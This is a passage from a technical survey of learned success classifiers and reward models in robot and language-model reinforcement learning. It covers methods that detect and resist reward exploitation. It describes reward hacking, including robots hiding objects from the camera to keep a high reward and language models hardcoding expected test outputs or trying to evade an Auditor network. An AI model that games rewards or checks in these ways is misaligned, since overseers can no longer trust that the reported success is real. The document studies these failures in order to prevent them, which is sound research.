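VICE is part of a broader proposal to describe tasks by *events* instead of rewards. The designer chooses an event, such as the mug being on the coaster, and the agent maximizes the probability that it happens. The logarithm of the event's probability at each step then serves as the reward. Fu and colleagues distinguish three objectives: the event should happen at every step (ALL), at one particular step (AT), or at least once (ANY).

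In one three-step attempt, the event has a probability of 0.5 at every step. In another, the probabilities are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.9. The chance that the event happens at every step is 0.125 for the first attempt and 0.00009 for the second, so ALL strongly favors the first. The chance that it happens at least once is 0.875 for the first and 0.902 for the second, so ANY favors the second.

The program can compute the ANY value backward from the end of an episode:

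$$\hat Q_t = \log\!\big(p_t + (1-p_t)\,e^{\hat Q_{t+1}}\big),$$

where $p_t$ is the event's probability at step $t$. Either the event happens now, or it fails to happen now and happens later. For ALL, the value is simply $\hat Q_t = \log p_t + \hat Q_{t+1}$.

Fu and colleagues compared the two requests by training a simulated running robot to reach a position, with the event probabilities set by hand. The robot's average distance from the target was nearly the same under both (1.35 for ANY and 1.33 for ALL), but its closest approach was 0.97 under ANY and 2.01 under ALL. When a robot arm threw a block at a target, the closest approach was also smaller under ANY (0.25, compared with 0.36 under ALL).

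ANY can overestimate the probability of the event when the per-step probabilities come from a classifier. The formula treats each step as an independent chance, so an agent that stands for 100 steps in a state with a score of 0.05 gets a total probability of $1 - 0.95^{100} = 0.994$. But a classifier's errors are systematic, not independent from step to step, and waiting does not make the mug any more likely to be on the coaster.

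### What the experiments found

Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a classifier that they trained only once, using states from a random policy as failures. They ran five trials of each method on three simulated tasks. The numbers below are average final distances to the goal under the every-step request, so lower is better.

| Task | Success examples | Classifier trained once | VICE | Correct sparse reward |
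|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point in a maze, from images | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged robot walks to a spot | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Arm pushes a cylinder, from images | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The walking robot started 3 meters from its goal and barely moved toward it with the fixed classifier. The results are clear for the walking robot and the arm, but in the maze the spread across five trials (0.29 for the fixed classifier and 0.19 for VICE) was too large for a firm conclusion. The at-least-once request gave similar results for VICE on all three tasks.

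VICE also beat a correct sparse reward on the two harder tasks, probably because its graded score gave the policy more guidance. On the pushing task, VICE did about as well as a hand-written reward that used the true positions of the arm and the cylinder.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial negatives. A random policy produces failures that are easy to classify, so a fixed classifier trained on well-chosen hard negatives might have done better. VICE also computes its reward differently. Collecting 10,000 images of success is also a lot of work for a person, and later robot experiments replaced some of that work with answers to questions about selected images.

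### When successes carry the label "failure"

VICE labels every state the policy visits as a failure, which is nearly always correct at the start of training. But once the policy has learned the task, many of the states labeled as failures are successes. The classifier then receives two images of a mug on a coaster, one labeled 1 because a person provided it and the other labeled 0 because it came from the robot.

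With unlimited data, this would do little harm. Suppose the classifier trains on equal numbers of success examples and policy states, a share $q$ of the policy's states are successes, and these look just like the examples. The best output for a success is then

$$D = \frac{1}{1+q}.$$

The classifier's score for a success state falls from 1 when the policy never succeeds to 0.67 when it succeeds half the time and 0.5 when it always does. A failure unlike any example still scores 0, so the classifier still ranks successes above such failures.

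In practice, a classifier trains on a limited set of examples. When the policy's successes match those examples in every way relevant to the goal, the classifier can reduce its loss further only by using irrelevant differences, such as the lighting in the example photographs. It may then score a new success no higher than a failure.

*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) measured the harm from using an agent's successes as negative examples. It studied generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which works much like VICE but uses complete expert demonstrations as positive examples. The agents followed written instructions in BabyAI, a simple grid world with keys, balls and boxes. In one version, called Oracle Filtering, a program used the true reward to remove the agent's successes from the discriminator's negative examples.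 The agent never received the true reward, so any improvement had to come from cleaner labels.

Filtering helped most when there were few demonstrations. On the task of going to a named object, it raised GAIL's success rate from 52.3% to 99.5% with about 2,000 demonstrations, but only from 98.7% to 99.7% with all 125,000. This fits the explanation, because a network can memorize a small set of demonstrations more easily than a large one.

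Oracle Filtering needs the reward that the method is supposed to replace, so it only serves as a diagnosis. For practical use, Żołna and colleagues proposed *Fake Conditioning*, which pairs each of the agent's episodes with a randomly chosen wrong instruction. If the agent went to the yellow key as told, the discriminator receives the episode as a failed attempt to "go to the red ball". The loss is

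$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}\big[\log(1-D(\tilde c,\tau))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\log D(c,\tau)\big],$$

where $\tau$ is an episode, $c$ its original instruction and $\tilde c$ the wrong one. This is hindsight relabeling in reverse, since it replaces the goal with one that the episode probably does not satisfy.

Fake Conditioning gives up some of the protection against exploitation. Suppose the agent stops one step short of the yellow key. Calling this a failed attempt to reach the red ball is correct, but it doesn't teach the discriminator that stopping short is also a failure for the key. Żołna and colleagues therefore added a second discriminator that learns to tell finished demonstrations from the same demonstrations cut off early. The table shows average success rates over three runs with the smallest sets of demonstrations:

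| Task | GAIL | Oracle Filtering | Fake Conditioning | With second discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 52.3% | 99.5% | 90.3% | 98.9% |
| Pick up an object in a given location | 60.4% | 98.2% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Put one object next to another | 26.9% | 66.7% | 91.4% | 98.2% |

The method needs several goals, because a task with only one has no wrong instructions to swap in. An earlier heuristic works with a single goal by leaving the agent's highest-scoring states out of the negative examples. This keeps genuine successes from being labeled as failures, but it also leaves out successful exploits, which are the most important states to train the classifier on.

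### Treating the policy's states as unlabeled

In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) argue that the policy's states should be left unlabeled, because they are a mixture of successes and failures and nobody knows which are which. If the designer can estimate $\eta$, the share of successes in the mixture, they can use statistics to compensate for the missing labels.

Let $\ell_1$ be the loss for a state labeled as a success, $-\log D$, and $\ell_0$ the loss for a state labeled as a failure, $-\log(1-D)$. An ordinary classifier would minimize

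$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{success}}[\ell_1] + (1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{failure}}[\ell_0].$$

No labeled failures are available for the second term. But the average of $\ell_0$ over the unlabeled states is $\eta$ times its average over successes plus $1-\eta$ times its average over failures. Subtracting the part due to successes leaves the missing term:

$$(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{failure}}[\ell_0] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{unlabeled}}[\ell_0] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{success}}[\ell_0].$$

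Suppose half of the policy's states are successes, and the classifier correctly gives successes a 0.9 probability of being successes and failures 0.1. If all of these states are treated as failures, the loss is 2.30 for each success and 0.11 for each failure, an average of 1.20. Most of this loss comes from successes that the classifier identified correctly. The formula subtracts half of 2.30, leaving 0.05, which is the failures' share of the average.

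A large network can abuse the subtraction. By pushing its scores for the labeled successes ever closer to 1, it makes $\ell_0$ on them enormous and the difference negative, although a real loss on failures can never be below zero. Xu and Denil therefore put a floor under the term:

$$L = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{success}}[\ell_1] + \max\!\big(-\beta,\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{unlabeled}}[\ell_0] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{success}}[\ell_0]\big),$$

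where $\beta \ge 0$ is a small allowance for the noise in each batch.

One experiment tested the method on a simulated arm that lifted a toy banana, using 50 demonstrations and five runs. As the policy improved, a GAIL discriminator kept accepting the demonstrations it had trained on but accepted fewer and fewer new ones, which is the memorization expected under the objection. With the new loss, the discriminator accepted all the demonstrations in both groups, and the arm learned faster and came close to expert performance. On a harder stacking task, the method clearly beat GAIL but remained below the expert.

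The weak point is $\eta$, which should rise as the policy improves, but Xu and Denil kept it fixed and chose it by trial. For lifting, 0.5 worked best. The discriminator tended to reject everything at lower values and accept everything at higher ones. The loss also specifies only how many of the policy's states are successes and, as Xu and Denil note, leaves which ones to the network. The network may therefore count a convincing false positive found by the policy as a success, which is the error that adversarial negatives were meant to remove.

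The same loss has a second use that is better suited to countering exploitation. Xu and Denil trained an ordinary reward model on states with known rewards and used the loss to train a discriminator to recognize states where the model's predictions are reliable. The discriminator's positive examples were the states with known rewards, and its unlabeled examples were the policy's states. They set the reward to zero whenever the discriminator's output was 0.5 or less.

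Without this check, the policies learned simple exploits. In the lifting task, the arm moved its gripper out of the camera's view and kept receiving a high reward after dropping the object. In the stacking task, it hid all the objects from the camera. With the check, the reward fell as soon as the gripper left the camera's view or the arm hid the objects.

### Learning values straight from success examples

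Another approach drops the separate reward. In *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021) define *example-based control* as the problem of finding the policy most likely to reach a state in which the task is solved, given a set of examples of such states. Their method, recursive classification of examples (RCE), adapts the recursion in C-learning. Its classifier $C(s,a)$ estimates whether taking action $a$ in state $s$ will lead to success later, so it serves as a value function.

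RCE minimizes

$$L = -(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{success}}\big[\log C(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{recorded}}\big[\gamma w \log C(s,a) + \log(1-C(s,a))\big],$$

$$w = \frac{C(s',a')}{1-C(s',a')}.$$

The first term raises the output for success examples, with actions chosen by the current policy. The last term lowers it for every recorded step. The middle term raises it again in proportion to $w$, the odds of success from the next state $s'$ and action $a'$. With a perfect classifier, the odds obey a Bellman equation:

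$$\frac{C(s,a)}{1-C(s,a)} = (1-\gamma)\,p(\text{success} \mid s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{C(s',a')}{1-C(s',a')}\right].$$

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, the mug is certainly on the coaster, and it stays there. The odds $x$ then satisfy $x = 0.1 + 0.9x$, so $x = 1$ and the classifier outputs 0.5. The odds are 0.9 one step before success and 0.81 two steps before. An output of 0.5 therefore means certain success in RCE, which is designed for the policy's successes to appear among the negative examples.

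Errors fade more gradually in RCE than in VICE. If the classifier wrongly assigns odds of 1 to a mug beside the coaster, and the policy leaves it there, the first term of the Bellman equation contributes nothing. The odds fall to 0.9, then 0.81, and drop below 0.1 after 22 complete updates. The odds of a genuine success can decay in the same way if the network learns to distinguish it from the success examples by some irrelevant detail, so even with consistent labels, RCE depends on the network generalizing from the success examples to new successes.

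On seven simulated tasks with 200 success examples each, RCE beat every method it was compared with, including VICE and a version of Xu and Denil's method. It learned to hammer a nail and to move an object between bins, two tasks on which none of the other methods made any progress. RCE also learned to reach for an object whose size changed in every episode, even though no state the arm could reach exactly matched a success example. It struggled to learn harder tasks from camera images, and Eysenbach and colleagues report that its probabilities are poorly calibrated.

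They also point out that success examples alone cannot determine how good a state is. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(\text{success} \mid s) = \frac{p(s \mid \text{success})\;p(\text{success})}{p(s)},$$

and the examples reveal only $p(s \mid \text{success})$. The missing $p(s)$ is how often the person who supplied the examples visited each state, successfully or not. RCE substitutes how often the state occurs in the robot's own data, and earlier methods, including VICE, make the same assumption without stating it.

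The assumption can fail when people and robots have different abilities. Suppose a person mostly puts things away on a shelf at eye level, while a robot mostly works near the floor. The high shelf is common among the examples and rare in the robot's data, so the robot learns to prefer high shelves, even though they may be much harder for it to reach. As a safeguard, Eysenbach and colleagues consider the worst possible $p(s)$. The best policy then reaches many of the different examples, so it should still succeed if a few of them are mislabeled. They found that RCE already behaves somewhat like this when it keeps collecting new data.

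### Old exploits can return

Adversarial negatives correct the classifier's errors only in states the policy has visited. If the classifier wrongly accepts a mug on either side of the coaster, the policy may first learn to place the mug on the left. Retraining removes that error, and the policy switches to placing the mug on the right. If the classifier trains only on the latest states, its negatives now show mugs on the right, and its score for mugs on the left can rise again.

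*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studies repeated retraining with language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model with a *reward model*, a network that has learned from people's comparisons which answers are better. In each round, the researchers collected answers from the latest policy, compared them, retrained the reward model and trained the policy again. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judges, which let them measure true quality exactly. Unlike VICE, this procedure labels good answers from the policy as good, but every round requires new judgments.

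Keeping the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some exploitation remained after the fourth under every design. Even with a repaired reward model, policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early exploitation. Restarting from the original policy was more reliable. The experiments used small models (the policy had 410 million parameters), so the number of useful rounds may differ for larger ones.

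### Searching for exploits in advance

A designer can also look for errors before training the policy that matters. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a separate language model to attack a reward model. The difficulty is knowing when an answer with a high score is actually bad. They use a second reward model, and reward the attacker with

$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)$$

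if the answer $y$ to prompt $x$ scores better under the target model $R_1$ than the original policy's average answer. The weight $\lambda$ is usually above 1, so the attacker looks for answers that the target likes and the second model strongly dislikes.

The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models of the time. These models gave high scores to answers without punctuation or with random text in the middle. The program paired about 1,000 such answers with good ordinary ones and marked the attacks as worse. It added these pairs to the training data and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies could then train for three times as many steps before they began to exploit the reward.

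Disagreement between reward models was a useful sign of low quality only when it was large. Its correlation with true quality was −0.70 among the attacker's answers but only −0.05 among ordinary answers. The method also cannot detect errors that both reward models share.

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) avoids using a second reward model. To find false positives, the method trains a language model on reversed preferences so that it tends to write harmful answers. At each word, it picks one of the model's likely continuations that the reward model scores highly. To find false negatives, it uses a normal language model and picks continuations with low scores. Correcting variants of 5% of the training pairs made the reward model more robust to tricks such as padding and misspelled harmful words, without reducing its accuracy on normal text. The labels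 depend on which model wrote each answer, so a harmless answer from the harmful model would be mislabeled.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) applies the idea to models that check individual steps of reasoning. A generator turns correct steps into incorrect ones that the checker accepts, which makes them hard negatives by design. The two models train against each other, so the errors become subtler over time.

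In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) leave the reward model unchanged and train a second network, the Auditor, to recognize exploits from the reward model's internal activations. A language model called the Hacker learns to get high rewards without being caught by the Auditor. Then, during ordinary training, the trained Auditor multiplies the reward by a number between 0 and 1 that is low for suspected exploits.

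To keep old exploits from returning, the method stores outputs that the Auditor missed and mixes them into later training. To avoid labeling good answers as exploits, it selects Hacker outputs that score higher than the answer people preferred but whose activations differ from those of a rejected answer in an unusual direction. In a coding test, a model trained with the full method cheated in 18.4% of cases, for example by hardcoding the expected outputs. The rate was 27.9% when Beigi and colleagues instead used all the Hacker's outputs as negatives.

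On the same test with Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary training led to a cheating rate of 56.9%. Bukharin and colleagues' method reduced this to 36.4%, and retraining the reward model on the Hacker's outputs reduced it to 32.3%. Beigi and colleagues say the Auditor does better because it checks rewards throughout training, whereas a policy can eventually learn to exploit a retrained reward model. But the Auditor is also fixed during this final stage, so a policy could in principle learn to exploit it too. The Auditor's access to internal activations may matter more. In a comparison of high-scoring answers, the reward model gave good answers an average of 0.91 and exploits 0.89, while the Auditor gave them 0.89 and 0.21.

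Training an Auditor on one kind of exploit protected only partly against others. An Auditor trained on sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) reduced cheating on code from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on code reduced it to 19.6%.

In robotics, a designer can also look for exploitable failures without training an attacker. Luo and colleagues run the initial policy, sort its outcomes into successes and kinds of failure, and compare the average score of each kind of failure with the average score of the outcomes it could replace. A failure that scores higher should become more common with training. They tried this on a task where an arm had to stack one cube and ignore a similar one, and predicted that wrong-cube stacks would increase in one of three arrangements. Training raised the share of these stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not raise it in the others.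 The check works only if somebody can recognize the relevant kinds of failure, and it can't reveal a kind that the initial policy never produces.

Some current robot systems instead rely on people to anticipate failures. For their assembly tasks, Johannsmeier and Narang recorded about 1,500 images of success and 3,000 of failure per task before training the policy. They included hard negatives, such as a memory module only partly inserted or touching the wrong slot, and then froze the classifier. This is practical when a person can list most of the ways a task can fail, but it would be much harder for a robot moving freely around a kitchen.

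Negative examples also cannot teach the classifier a requirement that the images don't show. If the camera view doesn't reveal whether the gripper has let go of the mug, labeling a held mug as a failure lowers the score of a released mug on the coaster by the same amount.

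## Human labels, uncertainty estimates and limits on optimization

Adversarial negatives include the policy's successes, mislabeled as failures. A person looking at the same images would not make this mistake, but a robot passes through tens of thousands of states in one training run, too many to label by hand. The designer therefore has to choose which states a person should label.

### Asking about the highest-rated state

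Singh and colleagues call their solution reinforcement learning with active queries (RAQ). The robot trains with $\log p(\text{success} \mid s)$ as its reward. At fixed intervals, the program looks through the states visited since the last question and picks the one its classifier rates highest:

$$k = \arg\max_t \; \log p(\text{success} \mid s_t).$$

The program shows this image to a person, who answers whether the task is done. It then adds the image to the classifier's training data with the label 1 or 0 and updates the classifier. The replay buffer contains no rewards. The program computes them from the current classifier each time it draws a batch, so one answer can change the reward for every similar state the robot has already visited.

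A common rule in active learning is to request a label for the example with the most uncertain classification, but Singh and colleagues found that this did not work well. Suppose the classifier gives a mug beside the coaster a score of 0.99 and a mug half hidden by the gripper 0.5. The usual rule would select the hidden mug for labeling. But the policy receives a reward of −0.01 per step for the mug beside the coaster and −0.69 for the hidden one, so it will learn to put the mug beside the coaster. The classifier has to avoid false positives, which occur only among states with high scores, but it doesn't have to be accurate everywhere. High-scoring states are also more likely to be real successes, which are scarcer than failures early in training.

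The rule is poor at finding false negatives. If the classifier gives a real success a low score, some other state will usually rank higher, so the person will never see the success.

RAQ labels only about 0.1% of the states the robot visits. To use the rest, Singh and colleagues combined it with VICE, which treats every visited state as a failure. A "no" answer adds nothing because the state already counts as a failure, so the program stores only the "yes" answers. These give the classifier successes from the robot's own attempts, so it can less easily use an irrelevant detail to tell the original examples from new successes.

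VICE needed two changes before it could run on a physical robot. The original version learned only from the latest attempts and needed millions of steps. The new version draws its negative examples from the whole replay buffer, which should also help keep the policy from returning to old exploits. The original also needed an action for each success example, which a photograph doesn't contain, so the new version fills in an action from the current policy.

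### The test on a real robot

For each of three tasks, Singh and colleagues supplied 80 images of success and trained a robot arm with four methods. They tested each final policy in ten trials:

| Task | Training time | Questions | Queries and adversarial negatives | Queries alone | Adversarial negatives alone | Classifier trained once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 1.5 hours | 25 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
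| Drape a cloth over a box | 4 hours | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Put a book in an empty slot | 3 hours | 75 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

Combining queries with adversarial negatives succeeded in all 30 trials. Which method worked better alone depended on the task, but this finding is less certain because ten trials measure how reliable a finished policy is, not how much results vary between training runs. In simulation, with five runs per task and only ten success images, the results of each method alone varied a lot between runs. The combination was much more consistent and opened the door in nearly 100% of attempts.

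Asking for yes-or-no answers also takes less human effort than some alternatives. Singh and colleagues cite an earlier method that had people compare pairs of behaviors and needed about a thousand answers even in simulation. They still consider about 50 questions per run a burden and suggest that a better measure of the classifier's uncertainty might reduce it.

### Smoothing the reward with mixup

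Singh and colleagues used mixup to keep the classifier's score from jumping. Without it, the score may stay near 0.001 until the mug is a centimeter from the coaster and then jump to 0.999, so the reward is about −6.9 for most of the push and almost 0 at the end.

Each blend combines two training examples and their labels:

$$\tilde s = \lambda s_i + (1-\lambda)s_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j.$$

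The program draws $\lambda$ at random between 0 and 1, and Singh and colleagues made every value equally likely. The correct output now rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the line between a failure image and a success image. This doesn't guarantee a smoother reward along the actual push, because a real photograph of a mug halfway to the coaster is not a blend of two other photographs. In simulation, mixup helped greatly with opening a door and picking up a ball but made pushing slightly worse.

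Mixup makes high scores easier to reach but doesn't make them more accurate. Scores that rise smoothly can lead the policy to a false positive just as well as to a success.

### A classifier that registers unfamiliar states

An ordinary classifier may give an unfamiliar state a score of 0.99, with nothing to indicate that this is a guess. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *MURAL*, use a classifier whose scores depend on how much evidence it has, based on a principle called conditional normalized maximum likelihood. To score a state $s$, the program trains two copies of the classifier. One copy's data includes $s$ as an extra success and the other's includes it as an extra failure. If $p_1$ is the probability of success according to the first copy and $p_0$ the probability of failure according to the second, the score is

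$$r(s) = \frac{p_1}{p_1 + p_0}.$$

If $s$ closely resembles many known failures, the first copy cannot easily fit the label "success", so $p_1$ is small and the score is low. If $s$ is unlike anything in the data, each copy can fit its label, both probabilities are near 1 and the score is about 0.5.

The effect is easiest to see when the classifier is a table with a separate entry for each state. Suppose $s$ appears $G$ times among the success examples and the policy has visited it $N$ times, each counted as a failure. Adding one success gives $p_1 = (G+1)/(G+N+1)$, and adding one failure gives $p_0 = (N+1)/(G+N+1)$. Therefore

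$$r(s) = \frac{G+1}{G+N+2}.$$

A state that is neither in the examples nor visited scores 1/2, and after eight visits it scores 1/10. A state that appears 80 times in the examples but has never been visited scores 81/82, or about 0.99. The policy therefore gets a reward for trying a new state, and the reward fades with repeated visits if the state is not a success. A guess by the classifier cannot make an unfamiliar state outscore a well-documented success. But visits also lower the scores of real successes, and a success visited as often as it appears in the examples ($N = G$) scores exactly 1/2, the same as a new state with no examples.

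Training two networks for every state would be far too slow. MURAL instead uses meta-learning to prepare the network in advance, so that one small update with the extra example approximates full retraining.

Li and colleagues tested MURAL on seven simulated tasks with five runs each, including mazes, arm tasks and a four-legged robot. MURAL generally learned faster than VICE and often reached better final performance. In one maze, VICE rewarded positions a short straight-line distance from the goal, and the agent got stuck. The MURAL agent kept exploring and eventually covered about 70% of the maze.

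These experiments show that uncertainty can help an agent explore, but they don't test whether it prevents the agent from exploiting the classifier. They also used direct state readings instead of camera images. When the classifier is a network rather than a table, an unfamiliar failure that shares some feature with the success examples can still score well above 0.5, because the copy trained to label it a failure fits that label poorly.

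### Taking the lowest score

Uncertainty can also lower the reward. The designer trains several classifiers from different random starting weights and uses the lowest of their scores:

$$r(s) = \min_k \; p_k(\text{success} \mid s).$$

The classifiers' scores tend to differ in unfamiliar states, as do the predictions of the ensemble of distance networks that Eysenbach and colleagues used for planning. The agent receives no reward if any one classifier gives a low score.

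Suppose each of five classifiers wrongly accepts 10% of unfamiliar failures. If their errors are independent, all five accept the same failure only once in 100,000 cases. But if all five accept the same 1% of failures, the ensemble accepts at least that 1%, and adding more classifiers of the same kind will not change this. Training can then move the policy toward those failures.

The classifiers are likely to make the same errors because they usually share training images and a camera. From directly above, a mug held a centimeter over the coaster looks almost the same as one standing on it. Five classifiers that use images from this camera will all accept the held mug. A person judging from the camera image might accept it too, but someone standing next to the robot would see the gap.

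Taking the lowest score also rejects more real successes. If each of the five classifiers independently rejects 5% of them, about 23% will be rejected by at least one. New kinds of success are rejected most often. An arm that puts a book into a slot missing from the examples may get no reward and learn to avoid a good solution. MURAL has the opposite tendency, since it rewards the arm for trying the new slot.

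### Keeping the policy close to where it started

A KL penalty leaves the classifier unchanged and limits how far training can move the policy. It protects well against exploits that the starting policy almost never produces, because making them common would require a large change to the policy. It protects much less against mistakes the starting policy already makes.

In the earlier example, none of the penalty weights reduced false positives below their initial rate, and the weight that produced the most successes raised them from 2% to 34%.

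A robot experiment in *CRITICHACK* shows that training on a learned reward can make a starting policy's mistakes more frequent. Luo and colleagues began with a policy that completed a simulated drawer task 17.2% of the time and acted on the wrong object 14.1% of the time. Training on the learned reward increased both rates in all five runs. With the simulator's own test as the reward, success rose at least as much and wrong-object failures stayed the same.

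Staying close to known behavior can also prevent real improvement. In the HIL-SERL experiments, Luo and colleagues tested a method that penalizes the policy for departing from demonstrated actions, a constraint related to a KL penalty. They compared it with a version of their own system that had no such penalty. Both had 200 demonstrations and received no human corrections during training.

| Task | Penalty for leaving the demonstrations | No penalty |
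|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory module | 8% | 48% |
| Assemble a car dashboard | 18% | 0% |
| Flip an object in a pan | 72% | 100% |

The method with the penalty did worse on two tasks and better on the third. The two methods differ in other ways, so the penalty may not explain the whole gap. Luo and colleagues attribute the low scores to demonstrations that were not good enough to copy on tasks that require quick reactions.

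Early stopping means ending training before false positives replace successes. It is hard to know when to stop because the classifier's score can keep rising while true success falls, as it did from 64% to 53% in the earlier example. To notice this, a person would have to judge episodes from both policies. With 100 episodes from each, the difference has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so an 11-point fall could still be chance. Stopping early also gives up any real progress from further training. Gentler training may only slow exploitation, as it did in experiments with vision-language judges.

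### Labels collected before training

Most recent robot systems use a simpler approach, in which people label many images in advance, including near misses, and stay with the robot while it learns. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) released software that supports hand-written rewards, fixed classifiers and VICE. It used fixed classifiers for two tasks, threading a cable into a clip and moving an object between bins. With 20 demonstrations per task, both policies succeeded in 100 out of 100 trials. The cable task took 31 minutes of training.

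HIL-SERL, the successor to SERL, typically trains a success classifier for each task on 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure. To collect them, a person steers the robot through the task about ten times and presses a button when it succeeds, which takes around five minutes. If the classifier makes mistakes, the person records more examples of those cases. The classifiers were 95% to 99% accurate, depending on the task, and the final policies succeeded in every trial. The only task without a classifier was whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, where a person judged each attempt.

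*HACTS* (2025) used the same procedure, again with 200 successes and about 1,000 failures, for a robot that had to close a trash bin. For Johannsmeier and Narang's larger image sets, an operator held down a button while the robot was in a successful state, and the program labeled all other frames as failures.

The false positive rate can't be inferred from an accuracy of 95%. If the test images have the same mix of successes and failures as HIL-SERL's training images, a classifier that rejects everything is 83% accurate. One that is 95% accurate makes 60 errors in 1,200 images. It accepts 6% of failures if all the errors are false positives, whereas if they are all false negatives, it accepts no failures but rejects 30% of successes. Luo and colleagues do not report the two error rates separately, and Johannsmeier and Narang report neither accuracy nor false positives.

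The policies' high success rates suggest that few false positives remained that the policies could reach. But success rates depend on much besides the reward. When Johannsmeier and Narang ran HIL-SERL with its original controller on their four tasks, its success rates ranged from 85% to 100%. With their own controller and the same input device, the range was 98% to 100%. A 15% failure rate therefore need not be caused by the classifier.

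Near misses help only if the training data shows what is wrong with them. *Position* (2026), which argues that robot reward models need data on bad behavior, tested a model that reads examples in its prompt. On harder tasks with tools, where a robot might make unsafe contact or take a shortcut, descriptions and videos of failure no longer improved the model's judgments. The model did better when the examples also included a score for each moment of the failed attempt. In one case, it sharply lowered the reward when the robot dropped a wiper only if it had been given these scores.

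### Labels collected during training

A classifier trained in advance can stop working if the lighting changes. *EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps updating the classifier using confirmations that a person gives while the robot practices. Each confirmed frame becomes an example of success. All other frames become provisional failures, even if the classifier accepted them and the robot received a reward. The classifier's mistakes therefore can't enter its training data as successes.

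A classifier that runs at every step has many chances to be wrong. If the false-positive rate is 1% per frame and errors are independent, 78% of failed episodes of 150 steps would contain at least one false acceptance. EvoHIL therefore gives a reward only if the score stays above a threshold for several frames in a row, or if the person confirms success. This removes brief errors but not a false positive that persists while the robot holds still.

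The system also depends on people confirming successes consistently. If $q(s)$ is the probability that a person confirms a success in state $s$, a perfectly trained classifier learns

$$p(\text{confirmed} \mid s) = q(s)\,p(\text{success} \mid s).$$

Suppose the person confirms 90% of successes in bright light but only 40% in dim light. A bright image with a 50% chance of success then scores 0.45, while a certain success in dim light scores 0.40. The classifier can also cause missing labels. If it detects a success before the person presses the button, the frame may be added to the training data as a failure.

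Zhang and colleagues tested six tasks on two types of robot arm. After the lighting changed, the updated classifier's agreement with people's confirmations recovered, while a fixed classifier's agreement stayed low. They acknowledge that agreement with confirmations differs from accuracy because some successes go unconfirmed.

In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) have the person who already resets the scene between attempts also record whether each attempt succeeded. They use these labels to train a vision-language model to judge further attempts, which a learned video model generates without using the robot. The policy then learns to imitate the attempts judged successful, which Guo and colleagues show is approximately equivalent to training with a KL penalty. The success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points over the starting policy, and 11.6 of those points came from the generated attempts.

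Guo and colleagues trained the judge on these labels because the original vision-language model was not accurate enough. The judge accepts an attempt if the probability it assigns to "yes" exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold should let fewer failures through, but it also discards more successes. Even a perfect judge could not detect errors in the generated videos. If a video shows a block staying on a stack from which it would really fall, the judge correctly labels the video a success, and the policy learns a movement that doesn't work.

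### What each fix asks of people

| Fix | Work for people | What it can catch | What it can miss or get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial negatives | Examples of success | False positives the policy visits | Labels real successes as failures |
| Active queries | 25 to 75 answers during training | The highest-rated false positives | Successes with low scores |
| MURAL | Examples of success | High scores based on little evidence | Failures that share features with successes |
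| Lowest score of several classifiers | No extra labels | False positives on which the classifiers disagree | Errors they share |
| KL penalty | Choosing the penalty weight | Exploits that are rare in the starting policy | Mistakes the starting policy already makes |
| Early stopping | Judging test episodes repeatedly | Exploitation that grows late in training | False positives that grow from the start |
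| Hard negatives | Listing likely failures and labeling images | Near misses that somebody anticipated | Failures nobody thought of |
| Confirmations during training | A button press at each success | Errors caused by changes in the scene | Successes that people forget to confirm |

The number of labels is a poor measure of the work involved. HIL-SERL's 1,200 images take about five minutes to collect because one button press can label many frames. Singh and colleagues' 25 answers take less effort, but someone has to be available for an hour and a half to give them. The 1,200 images also contain less information than 1,200 independent images would, since neighboring frames look almost the same. HIL-SERL still needs a person nearby to correct the robot during training. Without those corrections, success at inserting the memory module fell from 100% to 48%, even with ten times the usual number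 of demonstrations.

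## Vision-language models as judges of success

A robot that does hundreds of household tasks would need hundreds of the classifiers described so far, each trained on its own photographs of success and failure. A single vision-language model might replace them all, because it has already learned from images and text what mugs, drawers and coasters look like. The designer can write the goal as a sentence and let the model classify a video of the attempt as a success or a failure.

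### A yes-or-no question about a video

A vision-language model turns images into lists of numbers, combines them with a text and outputs a probability for every possible next word. To use it as a goal classifier, a program gives it some frames from an episode and a question such as "Did the robot successfully put the mug on the coaster?" The program then compares the probabilities of the two possible answers:

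$$p(\text{success} \mid \text{video}, g) = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}.$$

If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Changing the sentence that describes the goal gives a classifier for a different goal, without a new network or new photographs.

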